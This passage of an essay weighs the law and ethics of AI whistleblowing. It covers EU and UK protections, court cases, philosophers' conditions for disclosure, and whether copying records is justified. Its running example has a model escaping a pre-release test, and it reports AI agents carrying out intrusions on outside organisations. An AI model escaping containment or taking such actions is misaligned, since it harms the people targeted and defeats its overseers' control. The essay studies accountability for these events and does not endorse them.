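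A disclosure can be in the public interest even if it reveals no breach of law. The public interest is strongest when the disclosure reveals illegal conduct, weaker when the conduct is legal but reprehensible, and weaker still when the information only contributes to a public debate. An AI engineer who exposes a danger that breaks no law could therefore rely on the Convention where the directive would not help her, although she would need a stronger case on the other criteria.

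*Halet v. Luxembourg* tested how far this protection extends to someone who took documents. Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which obtained very favourable tax agreements for multinational companies. His colleague Antoine Deltour had copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents the day before leaving the firm in 2010 and later gave them to a journalist. After a television programme about the agreements in 2012, Halet contacted the same journalist and handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters.

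PwC identified him and obtained the right to register a €10 million mortgage on his assets, though it limited its claim for damages to one euro. It dismissed him in December 2014. The trial court gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine, and the appeal court upheld only the fine. Luxembourg's courts accepted that he had acted in good faith, but thought his documents added too little to what Deltour had already revealed to justify the harm to PwC.

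In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Halet by 12 votes to five. It held that the national courts had interpreted the public interest too narrowly and had counted only the harm to PwC. The Court then weighed the interests itself, including the theft of the data, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to PwC's clients. It found that the public interest was still greater, and that even a €1,000 fine was disproportionate.

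The court treated the theft as one of the harms to weigh, not as a reason to refuse protection. The Convention might therefore help someone who loses the immunity in Article 21(3) by committing a crime. But Halet took only 16 documents, and tax returns can't help anyone build a weapon. The court could well give more weight to the harm if someone published a log showing how a model had escaped. Halet also waited more than ten years for this result, so a similar ruling would do little for an engineer who needs a job.

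Deltour's case shows that legal protection can depend on which files someone takes. Luxembourg's highest court ruled in 2018 that whistleblower protection must in principle cover taking documents as well as disclosing them. An appeal court then acquitted him over the tax agreements, but not over internal training material that he had copied at the same time.

### British law

The United Kingdom left the EU before the directive's deadline and never adopted it. Its main whistleblowing law is the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which protects employees, agency staff and some contractors. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other kinds of wrongdoing. A breach of foreign law counts, so an engineer at Google DeepMind in London could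 report a breach of SB 53 or the AI Act. The engineer could also report a danger to health or safety that breaks no law.

The further from the employer she takes the information, the more she has to show:

- **Her employer.** She needs only the reasonable belief described above. The same goes for a lawyer she consults for advice.
- **An official on the government's list.** She must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's remit. The list includes regulators for data protection and workplace safety, and members of Parliament for any matter that a listed regulator covers. The UK has no general AI regulator, and the government's AI Security Institute does not appear to be on the list.
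- **Anyone else, including a journalist or METR.** She must not be acting for personal gain, and going to this recipient must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or a listed body, or reasonably fear retaliation. Fear that the employer will destroy the evidence can also be enough if no listed body covers the matter.

If the failure is exceptionally serious, she can report it directly to an outsider even if she has not reported it before and does not fear retaliation, but her choice of recipient must still be reasonable. A confidential disclosure to a qualified evaluator should be easier to defend than a disclosure to a newspaper.

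A worker who wins can get uncapped compensation. If she applies within seven days of her dismissal, a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing. However, she must show that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder than showing that it contributed. A disclosure is not protected if making it was a crime.

#### Bolton School v. Evans

Britain's whistleblowing law protects disclosures but has nothing like Article 21(3). In *Bolton School v. Evans* (2006), a technology teacher warned that his school's new computer system was not secure, then broke into it to prove the point and told the school what he had done. The school gave him a formal warning, and he resigned and sued.

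An employment tribunal ruled in his favour, treating the break-in as part of his disclosure. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It accepted that the law protected his report about the security flaw, but not the break-in he had used to confirm it. He lost because the school had disciplined him for the break-in.

Under British law, an employer can dismiss someone for copying records even if the copying only breached company policy, as long as the copying was the real reason for the dismissal. This is harsh on someone whose warning nobody would believe without proof. But if judges treated every investigation as part of the disclosure, employees could break into any system they were worried about and gain immunity by reporting what they found. EU law takes a middle course by protecting people who acquire information, unless acquiring it is a crime.

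British courts have been more sympathetic to people who disclose documents when a company tries to stop their publication. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), which involved a different Evans, two former technicians had given a newspaper internal papers that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breath-testing machine used by the police. The Court of Appeal refused to stop publication because wrong readings could lead to innocent drivers being convicted. An engineer with evidence that a company had hidden a failed safety test could use the same public-interest defence against a claim for breach of confidence, though that defence would not protect her from dismissal.

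Reform in the UK has been modest. The Employment Rights Act 2025 expressly made reports of sexual harassment eligible for whistleblower protection from April 2026. From January 2027, it will also let employees challenge an ordinary unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years. This could help a recently hired engineer argue that dismissal was too severe a punishment for emailing herself one document. As of early December 2026, Parliament does not appear to have replaced the 1998 Act or passed a law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers.

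### The evaluator in Dublin and London

Suppose the evaluator in the running example worked in Dublin under an Irish contract. The escape happened in a test before release, so it may not itself breach the AI Act. She would have a better case if the company was about to send the AI Office a safety report that called the escape a configuration fault, because she can report a breach that is very likely to happen. Irish law might also protect a report about the danger to people's safety, but nobody was hurt, and she would need reasonable grounds to think somebody could be.

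If she has something she can report, her notes in variant A should cause little difficulty. In variant B, Article 21(3) would probably cover the email to her home account once she had reported what was in it, but she is exposed until then. Variant C is better for her than it would be in California, since the logs support her report and the size of the folder isn't decisive. She would still have no good justification for including the unrelated incidents and her colleagues' messages.

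The two continents differ most on Variant D. An American court would probably count the mailbox search heavily against her, while under the directive's preamble the immunity can cover opening a colleague's emails. Irish computer-crime law mainly targets people who get round a security measure, and she used access that nobody had withdrawn. She could therefore have a real defence if the messages proved the breach and she reported them. A country with stricter laws on reading other people's correspondence might treat the same search as a crime.

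In London the evaluator's report could qualify for protection more easily, because a likely danger to someone's health or safety is enough. Her copying would have much weaker protection. The company could discipline her for the transfers in variants B and C if the transfers were its genuine reason for doing so. Taking colleagues' personal data without the company's consent can also be a crime, although the law allows a public-interest defence. Variant D is the closest to *Bolton School*. It could also be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 if she knew she had no permission to read the mailbox, because the House of Lords ruled in 1999 that employees can commit this offence on a system they are otherwise allowed to use.

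## When disclosing confidential information is morally justified

An engineer can be morally right to disclose something even if no law protects her. California law would probably not protect the evaluator in the running example if she told METR about the model's escape, but that doesn't make telling METR wrong. A report can also be lawful and still treat the people it accuses unfairly. Philosophers who write about whistleblowing mostly agree that breaking a promise of confidentiality needs a justification, but they disagree about what justifies it and when someone has a duty to speak.

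### Why the promise counts

The simplest reason to keep quiet is that the engineer agreed to. She signed an agreement, usually in return for a well-paid job, and the company let her see its records because she had signed. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, argues that breaking a promise can leave a "moral residue" even when it is the right thing to do, so the person may still need to apologize or make other amends. If the evaluator's disclosure exposed a colleague's careless joke about the escape, she might owe that colleague an apology, however important the disclosure was.

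Consent to confidentiality has limits, though. OpenAI's departing staff did not consent very freely when the alternative was losing equity they had already earned. Someone who signs a general agreement also probably does not consent to hiding a danger nobody has told her about. That second argument is weaker for a safety evaluator than for most employees, because she knew when she took the job that she would find alarming things and have to keep many of them confidential.

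Whether employees owe their firms loyalty is more contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many business ethicists believe that they do, though stronger reasons can outweigh this duty. Ronald Duska disagrees, because he sees employment as an exchange of money for labour. He may well be right about companies, but an engineer also has obligations to her colleagues. They speak frankly in incident reviews because they trust one another not to pass on what is said, and people who had no part in the problem can lose their jobs because of a disclosure.

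Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping their products secret from competitors, as Novakovic accepts. The public has an interest in keeping some AI information secret too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a clear process for whistleblowers partly because people could misuse disclosed information "to compromise safety and security".

### De George's conditions

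The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for when these reasons give way. He was writing about product safety in large corporations, and Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. Engineers may go public if they meet three conditions:

1. The product will do "serious and considerable" harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors did not satisfy them, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

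De George thought they had an obligation to go public only if they met two more:

4. They have "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. They have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The requirement for documented evidence is hard to meet. An engineer's certainty and professional reputation aren't enough, because the evidence has to persuade someone with no stake in the dispute. The requirement also gives her a reason to keep records, although De George did not say that she could break company rules to get them.

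As De George words it, an engineer without documents may still go public but doesn't have to. Novakovic lists documented evidence as a condition for disclosure to be permissible. That condition seems too strict for a confidential report to a regulator, who can demand the files and check them, but about right for a newspaper story, which can ruin someone's reputation before anyone has seen the evidence.

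The third condition can take years to meet. Jeff Morris, who exposed harmful financial advice at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, spent five years trying to get the bank and its regulator to act before he went to the media in 2013. An evaluator whose company plans to release a model next month can't wait that long. A later version of the conditions, in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, requires only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and the engineer's own safety. It also drops the word "documented" and accepts evidence she can access.

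### Davis's objections and his alternative

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought that De George's approach fitted real whistleblowers badly. He had three main objections:

- **Burden.** De George's approach treats whistleblowing as a duty to prevent harm when the cost is reasonable, but whistleblowers usually pay a high price.
- **Missing harm.** Some people who clearly seem justified do not prevent any harm.
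- **Failure.** Whistleblowers often fail to stop what they report, so few of them could have had strong evidence beforehand that they would succeed.

Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly opposed the launch of Challenger in January 1986, but managers overruled him and seven astronauts died. He then told a presidential commission what had happened. His testimony could not save the crew, and Davis thought it mainly stopped the company from giving the commission a false account, which he considered a wrong but hardly a "harm" in the ordinary sense. According to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study*, Thiokol treated Boisjoly as a traitor and eventually put him on permanent leave.

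De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the theory and his own examples. Their reply is reasonable about Challenger, since an accurate account of one accident can help prevent the next. It is weaker on the fifth condition, because Boisjoly could not have had strong evidence that his testimony would save a future crew.

Davis based the duty on complicity instead. He observed that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. Kenyon lists Davis's six conditions in *Repercussions and responsibility*. The person must belong to the organisation voluntarily and must have learned of the problem through her involvement in it. She must believe that the organisation is doing something morally wrong, and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals it. She must have good grounds for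 both beliefs, and both must be true.

The evidence for Davis's starting point is mixed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90 per cent of cases the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation that committed the wrongdoing. But many employees, such as the Tesla technician Lukasz Krupski, have nothing to do with the misconduct they discover.

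Davis's theory also covers only current insiders, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many people find counterintuitive. The theory would exclude Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson after leaving it. Someone could also end her complicity by resigning quietly, which would not protect the people in danger.

### Accusing colleagues and doing one's job

Sissela Bok wrote in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980) that whistleblowers "sound an alarm from within the very organization in which they work". She saw whistleblowing as a combination of dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. Because whistleblowers dissent, they must get their facts right. Because they breach loyalty, they should try other routes first, and they must be fair to the particular people they accuse.

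The last of these is easy to neglect when the danger seems enormous. If the evaluator says that managers covered up the escape, she accuses whoever called it a configuration fault in the summary, and that person may honestly believe it was one. She could report what the logs show and how the summary describes it, and leave the question of motive to someone who can interview both her and the summary's writer.

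Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think philosophers have concentrated too much on lone dissenters. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), they argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. It becomes a duty when it is part of how an organisation holds itself to account. In that case, an evaluator who reports a failed test through the proper channel is doing her job, much as an internal auditor does.

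Ceva and Bocchiola's approach fits safety work at AI companies well, and employers have an obvious interest in encouraging internal reporting. But Jing (2023), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that the approach relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well, unlike intelligence agencies such as the KGB and the CIA. AI companies are far less secretive than those agencies, but an engineer whose managers have suppressed her report faces a similar difficulty. Ceva and Bocchiola give her a clear duty to tell the company, but much less guidance on what to do if it ignores her report.

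### A serious, uncertain and lawful risk

All of these theories are hard to apply to the typical AI case, because nobody knows how likely the harm is and the company may not be breaking any law. The uncertainty about harm is the bigger problem, since none of the theories requires a breach of law. An engineer could therefore be justified in reporting a danger that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not cover.

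De George's first condition is harder to apply when the harm is uncertain. Suppose the evaluator thinks the model has a one in 100 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, although most probably nobody will die. Taken literally, the condition is not met, because De George wrote of harm that "will be done". It makes more sense to treat exposing people to such a risk as serious in itself.

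But multiplying probabilities by deaths can justify almost anything. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected toll of 8,000, and someone worried about AI could attach a probability like that to nearly any release. De George's fourth condition limits this reasoning if it requires the documents to support the probability of the disaster as well as its size. Logs of an actual escape would be some evidence of that probability. A general argument that advanced AI is dangerous does not justify breaking confidentiality, and an engineer can make that argument in public without disclosing any records, as Jacob Coxon did.

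De George's fifth condition requires strong evidence that going public would prevent the harm. The evaluator will rarely have it, because the company may release the model anyway or a rival may release a similar one. On his view, she would usually be permitted to disclose but not obliged to.

Davis's theory is easier to apply if the company is lying. Suppose the company repeats the configuration-fault story in its public safety report and cites her tests in support. Her work contributes to a deception, and she has a duty to correct it even if the model never hurts anyone. If the company admits the escape and says it accepts the risk, she has a duty only if accepting that risk is wrong, and informed people disagree about that. Davis also requires the engineer's belief to be true, which she can't establish beforehand.

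Ceva and Bocchiola treat uncertainty as a reason to report internally, because the company needs the information to work out how bad the problem is. Bok's approach leads to fewer firm conclusions, because she asks the engineer to weigh accuracy, loyalty and fairness in each case.

The theories disagree most clearly in cases like these:

| Situation | De George | Davis | Ceva and Bocchiola |
|---|---|---|---|
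| The company lies about a past failure that can no longer hurt anyone | His conditions do not justify going public | A duty to reveal it, if her work supports the lie | A duty to report it inside |
| The company openly takes a lawful risk that she thinks reckless | Permission, if the risk is serious enough and she has exhausted internal channels | A duty only if taking the risk is wrong | A duty to object inside; going public is dissent |
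| An engineer on an unrelated team finds proof of a hidden danger | Permission, and a duty if she meets all five conditions | No duty, because her work does not contribute | A duty to report it inside |

Davis's approach has an advantage for AI engineers, who can often tell whether a public statement matches the test results but can't tell whether a model will cause a disaster. But the approach does little to limit the damage a disclosure might do, and De George's concern with harm is a better guide to limiting it.

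How much the engineer has to lose also matters. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) raises the possibility that whistleblowing goes beyond duty because whistleblowers risk bullying, dismissal and even prison. Kenyon proposes that the more privilege people have, the stronger their duty to speak, because they are likely to suffer less for it. On that view, a senior researcher with savings and job offers has a stronger duty to come forward than a junior colleague on a work visa who has seen the same log. This seems right about duty, but the junior colleague's disclosure is no less permissible.

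### What the professional codes require

Codes of ethics are more specific than the philosophers about whom to tell. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States, and its *Code of Ethics for Engineers* puts public safety first. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) last revised its general code for computing professionals in 2018. ACM also shares the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* with the computing branch of the IEEE, a worldwide engineering society. The IEEE also has a short general code.

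| Code | Danger to the public | Confidentiality | Authorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | If overruled where life or property is in danger, notify the employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate" | No disclosure without consent "except as authorized or required by law or this Code" | No specific rule |
| ACM, general code | Report signs of risk; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act | Keep secrets unless they are evidence of a breach of law, the organisation's rules or the code; then tell only appropriate authorities | Only with authorisation or "when compelled by the public good" |
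| ACM, software engineering code | Disclose "any actual or potential danger" to appropriate people or authorities | Keep information private where this is consistent with the public interest and the law | Use an employer's property only as authorised |
| IEEE, general code | "Disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public" | No specific rule on employers' secrets | No specific rule |

The words "potential danger" and "might endanger" suit an uncertain AI risk better than the NSPE rule, which applies when someone has overruled the engineer and life or property is already in danger. A second confidentiality clause in NSPE's code, reprinted in *Engineering Ethics*, forbids disclosing an employer's confidential business or technical information without consent and states no exception. When confidentiality conflicts with safety, engineers usually put safety first. *Responsibility and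 Creativity in Engineering* cites the priority of public health and safety over client confidentiality as an example of how professional rules rank obligations.

The ACM's confidentiality exception may be wider than it looks, because the ACM also tells professionals to inform "the appropriate parties" fully about a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems. Hiding a failed test could therefore breach the code even if it broke no law, in which case the exception would cover records of the failure. The evaluator would still have to decide who counts as an appropriate authority. A regulator clearly does, and a newspaper probably doesn't. METR is somewhere in between, especially if the company has already invited it in.

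The ACM's rule on access is the only one of these that might excuse the mailbox search in variant D. The society's 1992 code allowed access only with authorisation, and the 2018 revision added an exception for the public good. But the evaluator could hardly claim that she had to search an executive's messages for the public good if the logs she already had were enough to report the escape.

These codes have little formal force over AI engineers, who don't need a licence to train or test a model. The ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals, but says its complaints procedure deals with violations by members. An engineer who never joined has no membership to lose, and the ACM can't reinstate anyone whose employer fires them for following its code.

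In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court said in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* that a professional code may sometimes express public policy, which could make it unlawful to fire someone for following the code. Grace Pierce, a doctor, had refused to keep working on a medicine for children and elderly people because it contained a lot of saccharin, whose safety was in dispute. She lost, partly because the court saw a difference of medical opinion and no clear violation of her professional duties. An AI evaluator who disagrees with her company about an uncertain risk could lose for the same reason. In California the evaluator would also have to find the public policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, so the ACM's code would not be enough by itself.

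## Whether keeping unauthorised records is morally justified

Philosophers and professional bodies have written much more about disclosing secrets than about copying them. Richard De George's requirement of documented evidence, for example, leaves open how an engineer may get it. The case for letting her keep records without permission has five premises:

1. Someone should disclose some of the dangers that AI companies keep secret.
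2. A disclosure without evidence will probably fail, or will unfairly damage the people it accuses.
3. The company may delete the evidence, or close off access to it, once an employee raises a concern.
4. No authorised way of preserving the evidence is good enough.
5. The copying does less harm than it prevents.

If all five conditions are true of a particular record, she may keep a copy of it. The justification is necessity, as it is for breaking a car window to free a trapped child, so it fails if a permitted alternative would have worked. It covers only the copy she needs, not a general habit of taking files home.

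### Some dangers should come out

In the week it fired the three safety researchers, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity", as Nolan reported. In one case its agents had targeted the Australian government for the second time. Organisations need to know about an intrusion so that they can check what the agents took or changed. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. An employee would have had a good case for warning the site's owners sooner.

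A company can argue that it needs time to fix a security hole before anyone hears of it. That justifies a delay, perhaps a long one if the hole is hard to fix, but it doesn't justify saying nothing to the people affected, because a confidential warning need not help an attacker.

Joshua Achiam opposed the "Right to Warn" letter but accepted that whistleblower protections "have to exist in some form", according to thezvi. Few people would deny that some secret dangers should be disclosed, but there is disagreement about which ones. An engineer has to show that the danger she wants to reveal is one of them.

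### What a warning achieves without proof

The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter weakened their warning by keeping their employers' secrets. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. A spokeswoman could therefore answer that the company was proud of its safety record, and reporters had no particular test or incident to ask her about.

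In 2025, Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher at Meta, and five other current and former employees accused the company of suppressing research on harm to children in virtual reality. A Meta spokesperson dismissed their disclosure as "stitched together" to fit a false narrative. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) pointed to six sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Meta maintained its denial, and MyJoyOnline reported that it called the central claims "nonsense", but senators could now compare the denial with the documents.

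Under American law, whistleblowers are sometimes expected to have documents. *Courageous Whistleblowers are not Left Out In The Cold* (2005) explains that someone who sues under the False Claims Act must give the government "substantially all material evidence" she possesses. The rule doesn't require her to collect more.

The main objection to keeping unauthorised records is that a regulator can demand the files itself. An engineer can help the regulator considerably by saying which log to ask for and swearing to what she saw in it, without taking it. Documents can also make a false accusation more convincing. A journalist who would doubt an engineer's memory may trust a page with the company's name on it, even if the engineer has misunderstood it.

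These points weaken the premise but don't refute it. An official has to believe the engineer enough to send a demand, and managers who have already called an escape a configuration fault will probably do so again. Evidence matters most when nobody can repeat the event, as with the escape in the running example.

### When evidence disappears

Sattizahn says Meta erased evidence from his team's interview with a mother about sexual harm to her child, who was under 13, because the data was "too risky" to keep. Meta's spokesperson said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn answers that the researchers did not question the child or gather identifying details, and that the mother had consented. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the data that might settle the matter is gone. Sattizahn wrote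 that in such cases the truth "only survives in the memory of the researchers".

An engineer can also lose access to evidence that nobody has deleted. Tomek Korbak says a guard walked him out of the building, and someone removed that way can't go back for a file. Sometimes only one record may exist. In a letter about the Hugging Face attack, Representative Casar's office asked OpenAI whether it was true that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. On a system like that, the evaluator's own test log might be the only account of what a model did.

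However, most deletion is innocent. Companies clear out old logs to save money and protect privacy, and a company that destroys evidence during an investigation risks serious penalties. When an employee loses access to a file, the company still has it, and a court can order the company to produce it.

Routine deletion is as permanent as dishonest deletion, and destroying evidence can be penalised only if someone can show that the evidence existed. Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence* quotes the lawyer Stephen Kohn as saying that even courts that punished copying might have decided differently if the material would otherwise have been destroyed.

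To justify keeping unauthorised records, an engineer needs a specific reason to expect that they would otherwise be lost, such as a deletion date, an order to tidy up a folder, or an earlier case in which inconvenient results disappeared. General distrust of companies is not enough, because it would justify copying everything she could open.

### Whether there was another way

The claim that no authorised method is good enough is the weakest of the five, at least as a general rule, though some evidence supports it. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research data from only one week of the agents' operation. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, and the senator suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. An engineer with a worrying log from another week could not have relied on the outside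 investigators to find it.

Internal records can reach the public without anyone taking them without permission, as Project Mercury shows. In this 2020 study, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook and Instagram. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that, according to court filings, Meta shut the research down after finding causal evidence that its products harmed users' mental health. The documents became public because American school districts had sued Meta and obtained them through discovery, in which a court makes each side hand over relevant records.

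It took about five years, though, and worked only because someone had sued and the files still existed. An engineer worried about an imminent release could reasonably decide that discovery will come too late, but she would have to look for a quicker alternative before copying the log. If a lawyer or regulator could get the company to preserve it in time, she would not need her own copy.

### Security details and other people's data

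An engineer who keeps a copy of a sensitive log at home creates a risk even if she never shows it to anyone, because she usually doesn't have a security team to protect it as the company does. A log that shows how a model escaped could help an attacker, and one from a biology test could be worse, because the model's answers may themselves be dangerous.

An engineer can reduce the risk by keeping the parts of a record that show what happened and removing the details of how it was done. This works well for an incident report, which can make sense without the commands the model ran. It works less well for raw logs, since an expert who doubts her account will want to see the details she removed. She should not take working instructions for a biological weapon out of the company, however useful they would be as proof. She has to rely on a regulator to see them on the company's premises.

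Keeping records can also be unfair to the people whose personal data they contain. Constantine Cannon's *Copying Documents to Support Your Claims* describes some of the files that Ivonne Saavedra took from her New Jersey school board, including a parent's bank statement and a record of a pupil's appointment with a psychiatrist. The parent and pupil were not involved in her dispute with the board, so even if her cause was good, they had no reason to accept her keeping their private information.

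AI logs can contain private conversations between users and a chatbot. If a model harmed one of those users, the conversation may be the best evidence. The user might well want it disclosed, but the engineer usually can't ask without first revealing that she has it. Removing names helps protect users' privacy, and so does leaving out every conversation that isn't about the harm.

### Misjudged fragments and the unilateralist's curse

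An engineer may also misunderstand what she has copied. The Independent reported that after Frances Haugen's disclosures, a Facebook engineering director complained that leaks were "often taken out of context". This is sometimes true, though companies have an interest in saying it. An engineer who copies records of a fault may not know, for example, that a security team has already repaired it and briefed the chief executive in person.

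The risk of a mistaken disclosure grows with the number of people who could make it. Suppose ten engineers can read a log, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each wants only to help the public, judges independently, and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. With 30 engineers, it rises to about 96 per cent.

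When several people can each publish a log, the chance that someone does so mistakenly rises with the number of people. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If N people each independently have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes the log is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Even if most of them hold back, they can't undo the publication.

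The fuller model in "The Unilateralist's Curse" treats each person's estimate of an action's value as the true value plus a random error. If the action does as much harm as the size of a typical error, four people are enough to make the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead about 50 per cent. One of the paper's examples is the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in the late 1970s. The four governments thought to know the secret had each chosen to keep it. The staff were trying to serve the public, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was making the Cold War worse.

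Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They suggest several ways to do this:

- They can share their information and reasoning, although this is difficult when the dispute is about whether to share information at all.
- They can raise the bar for acting. In a version of the model where true values and errors vary equally, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. One of four people should wait until her estimate is a full standard deviation above it.
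- They can leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution, even if they privately disagree with the result.

Letting an institution decide what the public should learn is probably the most practical option for an AI engineer. If she takes the log to California's Attorney General, an official makes that decision and can hear the company's side first. The company is also an institution, but leaving the decision to its managers makes little sense if they are the people she suspects.

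Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, is the obvious counterexample. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought leaking the papers was wrong, so a vote among those colleagues would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and reply that people may remember leaks that turned out well more easily than those that didn't, and that a fairer imaginary vote might include outsiders whom the decision affects. They also accept that other pressures can already hold people back too much, in which case deferring to the majority would make matters worse.

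Those pressures may well be strong at AI companies. An engineer can lose her job and a large amount of equity by speaking up, and her colleagues face the same incentives, so their judgements aren't independent. If nine others have read the log and said nothing, she should find out why before she acts. They may know that someone has fixed the problem, they may be frightened, or each may assume that somebody else has reported it.

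All of this applies much more to publishing a record than to keeping one. A private copy doesn't commit the engineer to anything, and it gives her time to check whether she has misunderstood. But each copy adds another place from which the log could leak. If ten engineers each keep one, and each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 18 per cent.

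Deletion can also be a unilateral act. If any of five managers can erase the only log, it can be lost because just one of them wrongly thinks it unimportant, and nobody can reverse that either. This is a fairly good argument for keeping a second copy, though not necessarily for an engineer keeping it at home.

### Whether secret copying weakens safety work

After Haugen's documents appeared, Facebook restricted who could read internal discussions on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity. The company said leaks reduced the "effectiveness, efficiency, and morale" of the teams involved, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. Fox Business' *Facebook’s pushback* reported that the company also limited research discussions on mental health and radicalisation to the people directly involved. In November 2021, Nieman Lab's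 *After a flood of leaks, the company formerly known as Facebook* quoted an assessment that the leak had not yet meaningfully changed Meta's products but had had a lasting effect on its research and integrity divisions.

In September 2021, Mark Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether Meta should stop studying its products' effects on mental health, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026). In an email quoted in 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked well for it.

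There is serious evidence that a leak can damage the research that made it possible. Meta did continue its research, and says it has approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. But Sattizahn says that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers edited the results of nearly every research report he published. If he is right, the number of studies is a poor guide to how honest they were.

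Defenders of Haugen can answer that the public might never have heard of many of the problems without her, as IDDP's *Nobody Can See Into Facebook* (2021) argued. They can also say, correctly, that Meta was responsible for its own reaction, but an engineer still has to consider a reaction she can predict. A better answer is that companies sometimes abandon uncomfortable research even when nothing has leaked. The filings about Project Mercury, for example, describe Meta stopping the study after it found harm.

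Achiam expected a similar reaction at AI companies. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later wreck a launch. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that teams had asked for her ethical concerns before launches, knowing she might cause a delay, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people will accept open objections from a colleague, but not that they would accept a colleague secretly copying their messages, which might make them trust that colleague less.

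Outside evaluators also depend on companies' trust. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has written that she wanted a reputation for honouring what she signed so that AI companies would give her confidential information. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". If companies responded to secret copying by restricting access in this way, the public could lose more information than one engineer's archive preserved.

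Nobody appears to have measured this effect at AI companies. A single discreet copy probably does little harm, but a widespread habit of copying could do a lot. Engineers therefore have a reason to make such copies rarely, though doing so could still be justified when the danger is serious enough.

### Whether good motives also shelter bad ones

A rule that excused anyone who took records with a good motive would encourage thieves to claim to be whistleblowers. An article in the National Law Review describes a man named Wyles who was planning a shareholder lawsuit and took confidential information unrelated to it. The company accused him of using the information to form a competing business. Sincere people can also deceive themselves. An engineer who expects to lose her job may find it easy to believe that the files she wants for her own case are also essential to public safety.

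It would be safer to judge people by their actions than by their motives. Someone who copies one relevant report, locks it away and takes it to a regulator within days has acted as a sincere whistleblower would. This test would protect her even if she secretly hoped to embarrass her manager, but that matters little. Wyles would fail it whatever he said about his reasons, because he took information that his lawsuit didn't need.

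Companies could misuse a test of conduct too. When Google dismissed four employees in 2019, it accused them of "systematically accessing and disseminating other employees' materials and work" and said it had dismissed nobody for raising concerns. But an independent judge can check what someone opened and shared much more easily than what either side intended.

### A copy that nobody uses

Suppose the evaluator keeps a copy of the incident report, nobody steals it, and she destroys it a year later without having shown it to anyone. It seems she could have wronged the company even though she harmed no one. A cleaner who secretly copies a client's front-door key and never uses it has still wronged the client, who agreed to let the cleaner in but not to depend on the cleaner's restraint for years afterwards.

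The company can make the same complaint about its report, because it gave the evaluator access on the condition that she not take the report away. Colleagues and users named in the report can complain that she put them at risk without asking. Their complaint is stronger than the company's, since they may have done nothing to give her a reason to copy it.

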